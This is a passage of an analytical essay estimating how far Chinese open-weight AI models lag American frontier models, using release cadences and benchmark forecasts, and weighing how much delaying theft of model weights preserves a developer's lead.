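| Z.ai | 2 | 58 days | 5 | 71 days |
| All five together | 16 | About 21 days | 19 | 17 days |

Most of the exact dates come from Epoch AI and Willison (2026). The 2025 figures start with Qwen3 for Alibaba and include only GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 for Z.ai, so they miss a release or two. The intervals also depend on what counts as a flagship. *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* (2026) lists K2.7-Code, a coding model that Moonshot released on 12 June. Including it would cut Moonshot's average interval for 2026 to 67 days. With Tencent and Xiaomi added, the labs released 24 flagships in 2026, or about one every two weeks.

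Most releases do not set a record. On the Artificial Analysis index, the open-weight lead passed from GLM-5.2 in June to Kimi K3 in July and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September. K3.1 Pro overtook Xiaomi's model in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The lead changed every 44 days on average. Moonshot took 99 days to improve on K3, while Xiaomi surpassed it in 67, so having several labs shortens the wait for a new best Chinese model.

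### Frequent releases and a constant lag

A shorter wait doesn't mean Chinese labs are catching up. Between records, the backward-looking lag grows by one day every day. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched the 64-day-old Claude Fable 5.1 on an index Raschka used to compare models over time. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

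Suppose each record-setting Chinese model matches the frontier of *A* months earlier, and a new one comes out every *T* months. The lag then ranges from *A* to *A* + *T* and averages *A* + *T*/2. If *A* is 4 and *T* is 3, the average is 5.5 months. If more labs join and bring *T* down to 1, the average falls to 4.5 months. It cannot fall below 4 months unless *A* also falls, no matter how many labs join.

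The second half of 2025 shows that frequent releases can bring little progress. In Epoch AI's table from that time, Alibaba's July version of Qwen3 scored 145.26 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 followed by 1 December, and the best of them scored 145.28. Over the same months, the American record rose from 147.4 to 154.0. The lag grew from 100 days to 229, measured from the release of OpenAI's o3, the first American model to score above the Chinese level. Epoch AI later revised V3.2's score upwards, but the model still beat Alibaba's best by less than a point.

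There are some signs that *A* itself has fallen. Raschka puts the lag when the weights came out at 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. But these are selected releases, and the index used comes from Artificial Analysis, whose main index rated K3 much more favorably than the ECI did.

### When will a Chinese model match Mythos Preview?

The forward-looking lag is the number of points a follower still has to gain, divided by its rate of improvement. If both sides improve at the same steady rate, it equals the backward-looking lag. A jump at the frontier immediately increases the forward-looking lag but not the backward-looking one.

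scaling01 made such a forecast in July 2026 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. He estimated its ECI at 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, by converting scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. He then extended the Chinese trend lines to that level.

| Trend line | Reaches 161 | 90% interval | Months after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 7 November to 22 February | 8.6 |
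| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October to 21 April | 8.8 |
| Best Chinese model | 7 March 2027 | 28 December to 18 June | 11 |

The table shows the best Chinese model reaching 161 later than Moonshot's, which is impossible because Moonshot is a Chinese lab. This happens because the national line is flatter than the lines for these two fast-improving labs. Each lab's line is based on few models, which is a reason to treat the December dates as optimistic.

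None of the three central dates had passed by 5 December, but indirect evidence suggests that Moonshot is on schedule or early. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, more than Claude Fable 5, whose ECI of 160 is almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. On those tests, Moonshot had roughly matched Mythos Preview when it launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 199 days after Anthropic's announcement. Moonshot could well reach that level later on the ECI, since K3 was weak at mathematics and needed another 5.5 points to reach 161.

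Z.ai's chief executive made a similar forecast. He told Elon Musk in June that GLM would reach "Mythos class" before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, 18.5 points above the estimate for K3. At the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 measured for Moonshot, closing that gap would take 16 months from July 2026, so Moonshot would match Fable 5.2 in about November 2027, a year after its release. This estimate is crude, and K3.1 Pro may already be ahead of that schedule. Still, a lab whose models match the best models of about five months earlier could need a year to match a new frontier model.

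Forecasts also depend heavily on the index used. On the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in July, scaling01's trend lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI, the trend lines showed Chinese models never catching up.

The lag could grow if the leading labs' better models speed up their own research. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

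### Matching Mythos Preview on one test

In one field, building exploits, a Chinese lab nearly matched Mythos Preview well before December. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 171 days after Anthropic's staff first had access to a version of it. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

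ExploitBench tests one skill, building exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Across many cyber tests combined, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

A single test can be misleading about how far behind a model is. In July, Kimi K3 led a ranking of web-page code with 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Fable 5, which would imply no lag at all. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%, The Decoder reported. Because there are dozens of tests, a model that is behind will match the leader on some of them early, usually long before it matches the leader in general.

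### What delaying a theft is worth

If rivals need *L* months to match a model by themselves, delaying its theft by *d* months preserves the developer's lead for at most the smaller of *d* and *L* months. If *L* is 5, a three-month delay preserves at most three months of lead, and a twelve-month delay at most five.

The calculation needs the forward-looking lag, which measures how long rivals will take to match the model that could be stolen. People who make the theft argument usually quote the backward-looking lag, which can be much shorter. If the crude estimate of a year for Fable 5.2 is right, delaying theft by twelve months would preserve the full twelve-month lead.

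Developers also keep models private before release, and a thief could steal the weights during that time. The table assumes that rivals still need five months after release to catch up and that, without better security, a thief would take the weights as soon as training finished.

| Time kept internal | Lead preserved by a 3-month delay | Lead preserved by a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 5 months |
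| 1.4 months, as with Mythos Preview | 3 months | 6.4 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 11 months |

Internal use therefore makes long delays more valuable but doesn't affect short ones. For exploit building, a thief who took Mythos Preview on 24 February would have been 171 days ahead of Z.ai's announcement, assuming the February version was as good as the one announced in April.

Nobody knows *L* in advance, which slightly lowers the value of a delay. If *L* is equally likely to be three months or nine, a six-month delay preserves three months in the first case and six in the second, an average of 4.5 months. Using the average *L* of six months in the formula would give six months, which is too high.

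#### Why the number of labs matters

*L* is the time until the first rival matches a given model. If each lab independently needs between four and twelve months to do so, with every time in that range equally likely, the expected wait for the first of *n* labs is 4 + 8/(*n* + 1) months. That is eight months with one lab and five with seven. If one of the seven failed, the expected wait would grow by only about four days.

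The real labs are not independent, since they share methods and chips. But GLM-5.3 suggests that the general point holds for exploit building. If Z.ai had failed, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would still have been available 70 days later, and it did well on Moonshot's own exploit test. That test isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, but without Z.ai the wait would probably have been months longer, not years.

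### Is five months "little"?

Saxe makes a similar argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, though about restricting access to models rather than stealing them. He objects that attackers could already download a near-frontier model for long hacking jobs, while the authorities and Anthropic kept defenders from using Mythos. If he is right, guarding the very best weights leaves most of the danger in place. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, sees a similar weakness in economic policy, where America's strategy of leading at the frontier may be losing ground to cheaper open models.

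RAND takes the opposite view of the weights. The stated goal of its 2024 report on securing them, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is to improve the security of frontier models. Irregular, the security firm that co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and describes five levels of security against them. The report predates the Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026, so it could not account for how soon followers would have models as good as the ones it was meant to protect.

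A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. At 14 points a year, a five-month lead is almost six points, so a thief with that lead would have a model that can handle tasks more than twice as long as its rivals' models can.

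Defenders can also use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers could get a comparable model. The researchers work for Anthropic, which chose to give that early access, and finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it. But if defenders found them at an even rate over the five months, attackers who stole the model three months before a comparable one was available would have had it before about 6,000 of the vulnerabilities were found.

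Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, is less worried. According to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), he pointed out that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. This is slight evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about the value of a head start, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and the absence of attacks might even mean that defenders used the extra months well.

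### Skills that followers still lack

*L* differs from skill to skill, but the formula uses a single value for all of them. When K3 was released, *L* was zero for web-page code and more than seven months for hard mathematics. A thief gets all of a model's skills, so the stolen weights stay valuable until rivals have caught up on every skill the thief cares about.

A defender of the theft argument can reply that most thieves want only a few of those skills. A criminal gang that wants to break into companies gains nothing from expert mathematics, and GLM-5.3 may be all it needs. But for a government that wants to speed up its own AI research or weapons design, the formula should use the longest lag among the fields that matter to it, instead of five months.

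### If the followers lose access to American models

Every measured lag comes from a period when Chinese labs could query American models, with or without permission. Rivals may need much longer than *L* to match a model that its developer withholds. If so, protecting that model's weights would be worth more than the measured lags suggest.

GLM-5.3 is a partial test of this. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and Z.ai still came close to matching it on exploits within 129 days. But Anthropic had put Fable 5, a model of similar general ability, on public sale 66 days before Z.ai's announcement. Fable 5's answers could have helped Z.ai with general coding, though probably not much with exploits. Withholding a model evidently doesn't stop followers for long in at least some fields, but nobody has yet tried withholding a whole generation of models for a year.

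Followers can gain from ideas as well as outputs. Ideas are harder to guard than weights, but RAND thinks practical steps can substantially reduce the risk of leaks. If developers guarded their ideas and outputs so well that *L* rose from five months to nine, a twelve-month delay in stealing the weights would preserve a lead of nine months instead of five. Protecting the weights is therefore more useful when developers also protect their ideas and outputs.

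### Repeated theft

A thief with lasting access to a developer's systems could take every new model as soon as it was finished, so its lag would stay close to zero however slow its own researchers were. The theft argument is usually about a single stolen file, which stops being an advantage once rivals have caught up.

If security delays each theft by three months, such a thief stays three months behind the frontier for as long as the security holds. The gap, which is the smaller of *d* and *L*, therefore lasts for years, and a short delay is far more useful than it would be against a single theft.

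Whether a thief could realistically steal weights repeatedly depends on how well developers protect themselves. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing the second of RAND's five security levels or moving into the third. She said the third level protects against insiders and fairly advanced criminal groups, while a developer that is a government's priority target needs the fifth. By that estimate, a determined state could probably steal weights more than once, though each intrusion gives the developer another chance to notice and shut the thief out.
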